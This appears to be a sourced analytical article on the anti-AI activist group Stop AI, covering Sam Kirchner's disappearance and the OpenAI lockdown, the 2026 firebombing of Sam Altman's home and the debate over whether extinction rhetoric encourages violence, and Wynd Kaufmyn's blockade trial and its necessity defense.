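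In his post, Reichstadter wrote that nobody knew "which day will be the last" on which superintelligence could be stopped. Someone who believes that has little reason to stay home to protect his position in court. But the group's trial plan required patience, and a defendant who ignores one judge's order makes it harder for his lawyer to persuade another judge to trust him.

The arrest also fit the organizer's 2024 plan for members to keep returning until a judge jailed them, and it brought some publicity. KQED ran a long article about it that included the defendants' arguments about extinction. The court case itself had produced only another delay that day, and the article did not say whether the arrest had caused it.

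Reichstadter was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial began. He was not on trial with her, although he was the one who had locked the doors. He spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall, at times close to tears, and repeated the call for a ban.

Neither Gazetteer SF nor the San Francisco District Attorney explained why, or what had happened to his charges. Prosecutors could have dismissed them, agreed to a plea or a diversion program, or put off his trial. When Kaufmyn was sentenced, Gazetteer SF still described her as the first Stop AI member to go to trial in San Francisco, so he had not gone to trial by then. There is also no public account of how long he stayed in jail after December 5 or whether prosecutors charged him over that arrest.

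## The disappearance of Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Sam Kirchner disappeared on November 21, 2025, the day he missed his court hearing. That afternoon, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat that the authorities believed had come from him. No attack took place that day, and no report has connected Kirchner with one since. He was still missing in July 2026.

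Most of the evidence about the week before comes from other members of Stop AI, mainly Matthew Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn. Kirchner's own account is missing. Reporters from The Atlantic and WIRED, the technology magazine that broke the news of the lockdown, tried to reach him without success.

### The argument over message and money

Stop AI's members had elected Hall as their leader on October 28. Hall told The Atlantic that he and some others did not fully support the gloomy messaging Kirchner favored. KALW recorded some of it outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters dressed as grim reapers chanted that everyone was going to die. At the protest, Kirchner said that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should stand trial for the attempted murder of everybody on Earth.

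On Sunday, November 16, members met to plan a demonstration. Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of its messages and that the meeting fell apart. They said he left after announcing that he would go ahead with his idea on his own.

Hall said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening. Hall said he refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might spend it on, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall showed the magazine his emergency room discharge form.

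None of the accounts gives the amount of money, but it was probably small. Stop AI was a volunteer group without formal nonprofit status or the wealthy donors who fund much other work on AI risk, according to *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of such groups. She also cites a count by the technology news site The Register of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Because the group was so small, Kirchner's friends, some of them also his co-defendants, had to decide what to do about him.

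Hall said Kirchner apologized on Monday morning but complained that the movement was going too slowly and that nonviolence was not working. Hall remembered Kirchner's exact words as "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

That sentence is the most specific public evidence that Kirchner gave up on nonviolence, and it comes from Hall's memory of what Kirchner said the morning after the alleged assault. As Hall recalled it, the sentence mentions no target or plan. Stop AI later wrote that Kirchner had made statements "renouncing nonviolence," but it did not quote them or say who else had heard them. Friends told The Atlantic that he had publicly committed to nonviolence many times and that they had believed him.

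Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that members then called the San Francisco police to say they were concerned about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. The group also blocked his access to the money and expelled him, though it has not said on which day.

For the next few days, Stop AI handled the matter privately. By its account, Kirchner accepted responsibility for the assault and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. Members last had contact with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20. At the time, they did not think that he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one.

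### Friday, November 21

Kirchner was due to speak at Stop AI's press conference that morning and then appear in court with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter. Some event times are approximate.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 4 a.m. | Kirchner writes on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI" | His own post |
| 8 a.m. | Scheduled start of the press conference, where Kaufmyn and Reichstadter speak | Stop AI's invitation and KQED |
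| Later that day, hour unreported | Kirchner misses the hearing, and Judge Maria Evangelista issues a bench warrant | KQED |
| Morning | Members find his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty | Stop AI's statement |
| Just before 11 a.m. | Police receive a 911 call about a man making threats | Data from the crime app Citizen, reported by WIRED |
| Afternoon | OpenAI tells employees to stay inside | Internal messages, reported by WIRED |

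Kirchner's post is his last known public statement. It would fit either a resignation or an expulsion.

The Atlantic reported that members went to his home after he failed to appear in court. They then called the police again and warned several AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he might be dangerous. If the hearing soon followed the press conference, they had less than three hours to notice he was missing, get to West Oakland and call before 11 a.m., which is tight but possible. The call recorded on Citizen may therefore have come from a Stop AI member, although WIRED did not identify the caller.

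The bench warrant was unrelated to the alleged threats. Judges often issue one when a defendant in a misdemeanor case misses court after oversleeping or getting the date wrong. The press reports mention no criminal charge against Kirchner over the alleged assault or threats.

### Inside OpenAI

The 911 call concerned 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, an address near OpenAI's Mission Bay offices. The company's internal communications team then told employees on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at the company's San Francisco offices before. The team also posted three pictures of him.

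Employees were told to stay in the building. If they left, they were to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo, presumably so that nobody could identify them. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and described the measures as precautions. WIRED did not report when the lockdown ended, and OpenAI did not give the magazine a statement before publication.

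These were sensible measures. OpenAI had a report that Kirchner might be armed and did not know where he was. He also knew the building from the February blockade. Keeping people indoors for an afternoon was a small disruption compared with what could have happened if the report was true.

OpenAI's Slack message began "Our information indicates" and gave no source, so it does not establish whether the report was true. OpenAI may have received the information from the police or from Stop AI, which had itself been talking to the police. The group's warning, the police broadcast and the company's alert could therefore all have come from the same few worried people in Oakland, rather than from three independent sources.

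### The alleged threat and the alleged weapon

Sources differ considerably on what Kirchner was accused of. Stop AI said in a public statement the next day that his behavior had made Hall "fear that he might procure a weapon" to use against employees of AI companies. It also said it was "unaware of any specific threat."

A police radio recording archived on Citizen includes Kirchner's name and an allegation that he might have already bought weapons and planned to target more OpenAI locations. In early December, The San Francisco Standard reported that people who called the police on November 21 said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." According to Techdirt, the newspaper also reported a police warning that he could be armed and dangerous. Goldman repeated the callers' claim in April 2026.

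If the callers belonged to Stop AI, their claim is hard to reconcile with the group's statement a day later that it knew of no specific threat. Perhaps one member had heard something that the people who wrote the statement had not. A dispatcher may also have recorded a caller's fear of what Kirchner might do as a report of what he had said. Or the callers may have been outside the group. The press reports do not name anyone who heard Kirchner make the threat, so it remains an unproven allegation. KQED wrote of threats that "authorities believed to have come from Kirchner."

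The evidence for a weapon is weaker still. No report from the police, OpenAI or the press has confirmed that Kirchner bought one. Dispatchers relay callers' claims over police radio before anyone has checked them, and "may have purchased" could easily be a garbled version of "might procure." Police later warned only that he could be armed, which was advice to anyone who might meet him rather than a finding that he had a gun.

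On Thursday the group believed that Kirchner had no weapon and no means of getting one. This is some evidence against the purchase, because members had seen him that week and were keeping him from the money. But they could not know what he did after they lost contact, and nobody has found him to ask, so the purchase is neither confirmed nor disproved.

### How Stop AI responded

WIRED had left Kirchner's name out of its story, but Stop AI published his name on November 22, along with its account of the assault. The group wrote that he had betrayed its core values and that it disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms." It also said it wished no harm on anyone, including people developing superintelligence, and was worried about his safety and other people's.

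The serious drawback of naming Kirchner was that it publicly linked a missing man to a possible killing that he had not attempted and that no prosecutor had accused him of planning. But the police had already broadcast his name, OpenAI employees had his picture, and strangers could hardly help look for someone they could not identify. City Journal, a conservative magazine that was otherwise scathing about Stop AI, credited the group with publicizing the disappearance and alerting the police.

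The group's delay in warning the companies is harder to defend. Members were worried enough to call the police at the start of the week, but in The Atlantic's account they did not warn AI companies until Friday, after finding Kirchner's home empty. They had some reason to wait, since he had apologized and was still talking to them, and a false alarm could have ruined his life. But a private message to OpenAI's security staff on Monday would have carried much less risk for him than Saturday's public statement did, and would have given the company four more days to prepare.

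Near the end of the statement, Stop AI addressed Kirchner directly, writing "We care about you" and telling him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from." The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, called that ending "really inappropriate" because hundreds of people had just spent a day worrying that the group's co-founder might hurt them. The reader also thought Kirchner had to stop working on AI in any capacity. Another reader replied that the group presumably meant only that Kirchner had not harmed anyone, which overlooks the harm Hall said he had suffered.

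The criticism of the slogan is fair, because a slogan didn't belong in a notice about a possible attack. The personal message is easier to defend, because Kirchner might have read it, and he would have had more reason to get in touch if he thought he could still come back.

Other activists also distanced themselves from Kirchner or appealed to him. PauseAI US, which had expelled him before he founded Stop AI, condemned threats of violence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. It acknowledged organizing a protest with him outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was using the name No AGI.

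John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner, publicly begged him not to do anything violent and warned that violence would fail and badly damage the movement. Sherman then took down his 2024 interview with Kirchner and a documentary he had made with the group, which had about 60,000 views, according to Techdirt. He may have wanted to avoid spreading their message at a dangerous moment, but the removals made it harder for the public to check what Kirchner had said before he disappeared. Weiss-Blatt had kept copies and used them to argue that predictions of extinction push vulnerable people toward violence. The dispute over that claim intensified after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

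### What members said they would change

Most of the changes members have described concern the group's message, which Hall wanted to make more hopeful. He also told The Atlantic that he wanted to help organize a global general strike before AI had taken so many jobs that striking would no longer put pressure on anyone.

An adviser to the group wrote that he felt responsible for not having realized that Kirchner might "act out to this extent," though he said there had been friction and that he and the local organizers had pushed back against Kirchner on some matters. When Gazetteer SF asked Kaufmyn about Kirchner at the start of her trial in 2026, she said that "we can all learn from our past mistakes" but did not say which mistakes she meant.

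On the Monday after the alleged assault, members needed to know who should control the money during a dispute, when to warn a company, and whether to immediately remove someone who rejects nonviolence in private. Making the group's message gentler would not have settled these questions, and neither Hall nor Kaufmyn proposed rules for them in their published comments.

By April 2026 Stop AI had five leaders instead of one, which might help because a member with a grievance no longer had a single person to confront. The group has not said that this was the reason for the change. In a post that month, it described those leaders as committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements," Goldman reported. The mention of statements matters because, by Hall's account, Kirchner's words had been one of the clearest warnings the group received.

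### The search

Kirchner took his bicycle but left his laptop and phone behind, so nobody could use them to trace him. Kaufmyn and another associate told The Atlantic in early December that he was probably camping somewhere. His friends said they had been looking for him every day for almost two weeks. The police were also still searching.

In mid-April 2026, Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing. Gazetteer SF reported that no one in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, more than six months after he vanished. At her livestreamed press conference, Kaufmyn turned to the camera and asked him to contact the group, saying, "We're worried about you and we really care about you."

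Kirchner was still missing on July 11, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal returned to the case in an article about hard-line opponents of AI. Two days later, Kahan (2026) called the disappearance mysterious in *A leader of the anti-AI movement has disappeared and activists are preparing for war*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Ynet, and wrote that it had raised fears of a turn to violence against technology companies and their computing infrastructure.

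## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman and the dispute over rhetoric

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt no one. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted in PauseAI's online chat and briefly joined Stop AI's forum, though neither group counted him as a member. The attack renewed an argument about whether warnings of human extinction lead people to violence.

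### The attack and the criminal case

The most detailed account is in *Criminal Complaint*, the document by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) that opened the federal case. She wrote that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, apparently the building whose doors Stop AI had chained in February 2025. He hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter on him.

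They also found a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning," Moreno-Gama wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example." The second part was about "our impending extinction," and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

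Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The second charge refers to the firebomb, because federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

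District Attorney Brooke Jenkins, whose office also prosecuted Wynd Kaufmyn, charged Moreno-Gama under state law with two counts of attempted murder and nine other crimes. According to her office's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), he traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets.

He pleaded not guilty on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and attributed his actions to an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be," as quoted in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

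At a bail hearing in May, a prosecutor said the suspect had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and buy kerosene. Ward said the suspect had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail to protect the public but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The planning does not prove that he was sane, because people with delusions can still carry out complicated plans.

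On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment in place of prosecution. His lawyers were not pursuing it at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. The federal charges were still pending.

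### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. On December 3, 2025, he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." None of his messages explicitly called for violence, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), though moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had attended no events. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

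His contact with Stop AI was briefer. The group said he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again.

Both groups had an interest in playing down the connection, and Stop AI is the only source for its account of the exchange. But no court paper or news report has contradicted either group. Villalobos named neither group in her affidavit, although she included only what she needed to justify an arrest.

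A question about forum rules is not a threat, and Stop AI could hardly have done much more about it. The ban kept talk of violence off its forum but could not change what he thought. According to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

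Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder. The institute's president called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious that people would associate them with the attack.

### Guido Reichstadter and who speaks for Stop AI

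On April 14, Stop AI wrote on X that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism." In the same post, the group said it had removed both of its main founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. Duffy reported that the group cited their "provocative statements regarding violence" as a reason, but she did not specify which statements it meant.

In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head," as quoted by Techdirt. He remained one of Stop AI's central organizers for months after that.

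His removal is also hard to reconcile with his later appearances. In November 2025, Stop AI presented him as one of its defendants in a press invitation. In June 2026, less than two months after the group said it had removed him, he spoke at its press conference for Kaufmyn's trial. Gazetteer SF identified him as a Stop AI activist in a photo caption and called him "arguably the most radical and well-known activist currently affiliated" with the group.

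He may have rejoined by then, or the group may have removed him only from its leadership. Stop AI has no public list of members, so outsiders cannot check. Even if he was no longer a member, a reporter who saw him at the microphone had good reason to assume that he spoke for Stop AI, because he had co-founded the group and chained OpenAI's doors beside Kaufmyn.

But the group chose who spoke at its own event. By giving him a prominent place there, it weakened the disavowal it had made in April, when many people were asking whether it tolerated violent talk. The public will judge a small group largely by the person reporters recognize, even if its five leaders agree on a policy of nonviolence.

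### How a warning might justify violence

Some Silicon Valley figures responded to the attack by accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a more careful version of the case in Techdirt after Kirchner's disappearance. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

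1. An AI company will soon kill everyone unless someone stops it.
2. The people running it know this, so they are would-be murderers.
3. Prison, or even death, is a small price for preventing extinction.
4. Peaceful methods are too slow.
5. Hurting those people is therefore justified, in the way that it can be justified to hurt a gunman who is about to shoot a crowd.

Stop AI's members have said things close to the first three steps. The group accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth." Reichstadter wrote of the company, "These people want to see you dead." Kirchner told a podcast in 2024 that he was willing to die for the cause. According to Matthew Hall, Kirchner had also reached the fourth step by November 2025.

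The group rejects the fifth step, but Weiss-Blatt worries that a few listeners will take it on their own. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence.

Other critics go further and treat peaceful conduct as proof of bad faith. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI under the name thezvi, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person wrote that if Altman is likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified," so nobody who condemns them can believe the warning. By that reasoning, people who fear AI must be either dangerous or lying. The argument assumes that violence would work and that nobody could have a moral objection to it.

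### Whether violence would help

The fifth step does not follow from the first four, because they leave out whether the violence would reduce the danger. Nate Soares replied to the critics, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." If someone killed Altman, OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its competitors would carry on. The same omission weakens the necessity defense for a blockade.

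Stop AI is in a weak position to argue that violence wouldn't work, because a follower who believed its claim that repeated barricades could stop AGI might expect arson to work even better. The group therefore also needs the moral objection that trying to kill people is wrong even when it might help. Mowshowitz makes both objections and says that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective."

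Activists also say that violence would ruin their cause. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy he feared that such attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. But Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told her that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the movement against AI was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe.

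OpenAI's staff reacted differently. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on model safety, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers," though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Violence may well backfire, but activists cannot be sure it will, which is another reason to oppose it on moral grounds.

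### Giving frightened people something else to do

Sizemore argued that the attack made Stop AI's work more important, because that work gives people "something other than violence to do." PauseAI likewise said that without organized, peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint.

This is plausible, since a group can give a frightened person friends, tasks and a reason to wait. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave it some support when he told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behavior. He thought it was wrong to blame violence on such groups simply for existing.

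Weiss-Blatt could answer that the groups help create the desperation they offer to relieve. Both effects could be real, and which is larger probably depends on how a group talks. A group that warns someone of a serious danger and invites him to a meeting seems less likely to make him desperate than one that tells him murderers will kill his family within a year and that nothing has worked.

### True warnings and inflammatory words

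An attack is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and a frightened driver assaults the mayor, the assault doesn't change how safe the bridge is. Altman himself has warned of "lights out for all of us," and few people would blame him for a firebomb thrown at his home. Mowshowitz objected that some critics wanted to silence the claim of extinction risk without asking whether it was true.

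He considered it acceptable to say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But he urged people to stop calling opponents "murderers" or "evil," and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think those statements are accurate. He also called a statement by Reichstadter about the attack "quite bad."

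Stop AI has often used the kind of language he objects to. According to Techdirt, its X account once called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer." Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. At the June 2026 press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger, whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads." Krueger was urging nonviolent action, but people generally think it is right to use force against someone holding a gun to their head.

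### What the known cases can prove

The dispute rests on very few cases, and some of those cited in April 2026 had no reported connection to fears of extinction.

| Case | Tie to Stop AI | Tie to fear of extinction | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Kirchner, November 2025 | Co-founder | Central to his activism | Alleged assault and threats; no known attack on a company |
| Shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home, April 7, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Someone left a note reading "no data centers" |
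| Daniel Moreno-Gama, April 10, 2026 | Briefly joined its forum | Wrote about "our impending extinction" | Pleaded not guilty to attempted murder |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 12, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Two arrests for negligent discharge; OpenAI said it was unrelated to Altman |

Moreno-Gama's case gives the critics their best evidence. If he wrote the document, fear of extinction very probably influenced his choice of target. It is much less clear that the fear made him violent, because his lawyers say he was psychotic and his remark about Mangione suggests he was also thinking of a killing unrelated to AI.

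Kirchner had far more exposure to Stop AI's message and had written some of it. But Hall, Kaufmyn and the others had heard the same message for months, and they called the police about his alleged threats.

These cases also give little support to the activists' side. Moreno-Gama had belonged to a peaceful group's chat server for about two years, and Kirchner had helped lead a nonviolent campaign. If the allegations are true, having a nonviolent way to act was not enough for either of them. But people whom a group has talked out of violence rarely make the news, so nobody knows how many there are.

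Nobody has reported that Moreno-Gama saw John Sherman's documentary about Stop AI, and even if the film had turned one viewer violent, that would be one in about 60,000. To measure the effect of such warnings, researchers would have to compare people who heard them with similar people who did not, and a single alleged firebombing is far too little evidence for that. Threats against public figures of all kinds had also been rising when the attack happened.

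Stop AI tells AI companies to take precautions against a harm that nobody has proved will happen. By the same standard, it should stop calling people murderers now rather than wait for better evidence.

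## The trial and jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury found Wynd Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanors for her part in the February 2025 blockade. Judge Michael Begert dismissed one of the four and sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She turned herself in on August 14, expecting to serve about half her sentence.

The trial got little press coverage. Gazetteer SF reported on Stop AI's press conferences before the trial and after the sentencing, and the District Attorney's office summarized the evidence in a press release. Neither described the instructions Begert gave the jury, so it is uncertain whether jurors could consider necessity, the defense Stop AI had planned its trial around.

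### A single defendant

In December 2025, Kaufmyn was awaiting trial with Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. By June, Kirchner was missing. Prosecutors tried Kaufmyn without Reichstadter for reasons they have not made public.

Kaufmyn probably benefited from being tried alone, as a 68-year-old retired teacher accused over her actions on one Saturday afternoon. Jurors at a joint trial might have heard about four blockades and about Reichstadter's return to OpenAI in defiance of a court order, and they might have recognized Kirchner's name from news reports about the lockdown.

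Kaufmyn had not put on the chain herself; KQED reported that Reichstadter did. The San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her of "placing a chain and locking the OpenAI headquarters." But in its summary of the trial evidence, the office wrote only that "the protesters" had placed the chain and that Kaufmyn was among those who sat in front of it.

Whether Kaufmyn locked the doors herself affects her reputation more than her guilt. None of the four charges required it, and California law treats someone who knowingly helps with a crime as guilty of it.

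### The case for each side

Assistant District Attorney Michael Foley prosecuted the case with help from an investigator and two paralegals. His evidence included the chain, the "large Master Lock" that held it, OpenAI's 911 call and the protesters' refusal to move to the sidewalk.

Kaufmyn did not really deny what she had done, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the World," 2026). Foley therefore had little to prove except what Kaufmyn had intended and known, and Kirchner had announced the purpose of the blockade through a bullhorn.

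Kaufmyn's refusal to move was probably the most damaging fact. It showed that she had stayed after the police told her to leave. It also helped the prosecution rebut any claim that she had no lawful way to protest, because officers had offered to let her do so a few feet away.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. She called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness. Her team had also hoped to revive its subpoena of Sam Altman, but there is no sign that he testified.

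Russell's testimony to the jury has not become public. He was well placed to explain why many researchers fear they could not control a superintelligence, which would have made Kaufmyn's fear look reasonable. It would have been harder for him to show that sitting in front of a closed office would make anyone safer. Foley could have asked him about that, and about Russell's own approach, which has been to call for regulation.

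It is also unknown how long the jury deliberated. The District Attorney announced the verdict on Tuesday, June 9, so a trial that opened in June lasted at most seven court days, including jury selection. The Golden Gate Bridge jury deliberated for about three weeks, though it had seven defendants and a felony charge to consider.

Foley thanked the jurors for staying "focused on the facts of the case and the governing law." Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was surprised they had convicted her on every count after hearing Russell. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said.

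### Stuart Russell in two courtrooms

A few weeks earlier, Russell had testified in another case about OpenAI, which Elon Musk had co-founded and was suing in federal court in Oakland. Russell took the stand on May 4 as the only expert Musk's side called to discuss AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026).

Four days before that, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had barred Russell from talking about extinction or catastrophe. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, objected that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. The judge agreed that AI carried risks but replied, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," NTD reported. She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also did not want the subject exploited in her courtroom "for the world to see."

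Jurors therefore heard a milder version of Russell's views. He told them that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he had not directly evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies.

Russell had gone further in pre-trial testimony on December 2, 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* called an exchange about extinction in that testimony "fascinating-slash-terrifying." The testimony was public, but the jurors in Musk's case did not hear Russell discuss extinction in court.

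Gonzalez Rogers had good reasons for her ruling. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to the company's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). His claims depended on what people had promised, what they did with the money and when he found out. The risk that a charity's work could kill everyone does not make a promise to run that charity more binding.

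Molo's one fair reply was that OpenAI presented itself as a company trying to prevent such disasters, so jurors arguably needed to understand the danger to understand its mission. But jurors could learn that the founders had worried about extinction without hearing an expert say the worry was correct, and Musk had already told them that AI "could also kill everyone."

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the decision was based on when Musk sued, the argument about extinction had almost no bearing on it.

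Kaufmyn's trial could raise a different question because a defendant who claims necessity must prove there was an emergency, which makes the danger part of the legal case. If a man breaks into a pharmacy to get medicine for a dying friend, his jury needs to hear from a doctor about how sick the friend was. A jury deciding whether AI created an emergency might need an expert for the same reason.

If Begert had ruled out every defense based on the danger or on Kaufmyn's beliefs about it, extinction would have been as irrelevant in his courtroom as in Gonzalez Rogers's, and he would have had good reason not to let Russell testify.

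### Whether the jury considered necessity

When the trial opened, Begert had not decided whether to allow the necessity defense. Russell's testimony is the best evidence that Begert later allowed it. Kaufmyn's surprise at the verdicts also suggests that he did, since she seems to have believed that the testimony could have led jurors to acquit her.

Ynet gave the most direct account, reporting that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Taken literally, this means jurors considered a necessity defense and rejected it. But the article appeared two months after the verdict and relied partly on American and British press reports. It also described police telling the protesters to let employees into the building, although KQED had reported that the office was closed that day. Its sentence about the jury may just be a loose way of saying that Kaufmyn lost.

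Other evidence suggests that Begert refused the defense. *Hsiung*, which was only about two months old, bound him and treats a planned protest as not an emergency. Stop AI had announced its sit-in beforehand. Kaufmyn had guessed that the trial would take ten days with the necessity defense and less without it, and it seems to have taken less than ten. The District Attorney's press release did not mention necessity, though prosecutors who had just defeated such an unusual defense might have said so.

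Begert could also have let Russell testify and refused the defense afterward, since judges usually decide on jury instructions after hearing the evidence. Begert might have found Russell convincing about the danger and still seen no evidence that Kaufmyn lacked a legal alternative.

Begert may instead have allowed only the mistake-of-law defense from *Hsiung*. If Mishaan asked for a jury instruction on that defense and had evidence for it, Begert would have needed a good reason to refuse because, according to a summary on the online legal archive animallaw.info, the appeals court had treated the defense as a constitutional right.

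Russell's testimony supports that defense less than Hsiung's legal opinions did. As a computer scientist, Russell could tell jurors that Kaufmyn's fear had a basis, but he could hardly show that she thought a blockade was legal.

Jurors could therefore probably consider at least one of the two defenses, but the public evidence does not show which, and the meaning of the verdict depends on that.

| What Begert allowed | What jurors had to decide | What the guilty verdicts mean |
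|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Whether Kaufmyn had proved all six conditions | All twelve jurors thought she had failed to prove at least one |
| Mistake of law only | Whether she might honestly have believed that necessity made the blockade legal | They were sure she had the intent required for trespass, whatever they thought of AI |
| Neither | Whether she had committed the crimes as the law defines them | They reached no conclusion about AI or her reasons |

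Even in the first case, jurors could have rejected the defense for reasons unrelated to AI's danger, so rejecting it did not mean they found AI safe.

In the last case, a conviction was almost certain from the start, because Kaufmyn admitted most of what prosecutors had to prove. Ordinary jurors would not have been asked about extinction, as Stop AI had promised they would be, even though an expert on the subject had sat in front of them.

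Kaufmyn's disappointment in the jurors was a little unfair, whichever defense they were considering. They had sworn to apply the law, and a person could share her fear of AI and still think she was guilty of refusing to leave.

### The dismissed charge

After the verdict, Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Begert did so "because of first amendment issues," and no fuller explanation has become public.

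He may have relied on the statute, since Section 602.1 of the Penal Code exempts people on the premises whose activities the state or federal constitution protects. A prosecutor could also stretch its ban on "obstructing or intimidating" people to cover a noisy but lawful picket line, so a judge might reasonably worry about using it against protesters.

Chaining a company's doors in protest is not speech, and Begert evidently did not think the Constitution protected the blockade as a whole, since he left the trespass conviction in place.

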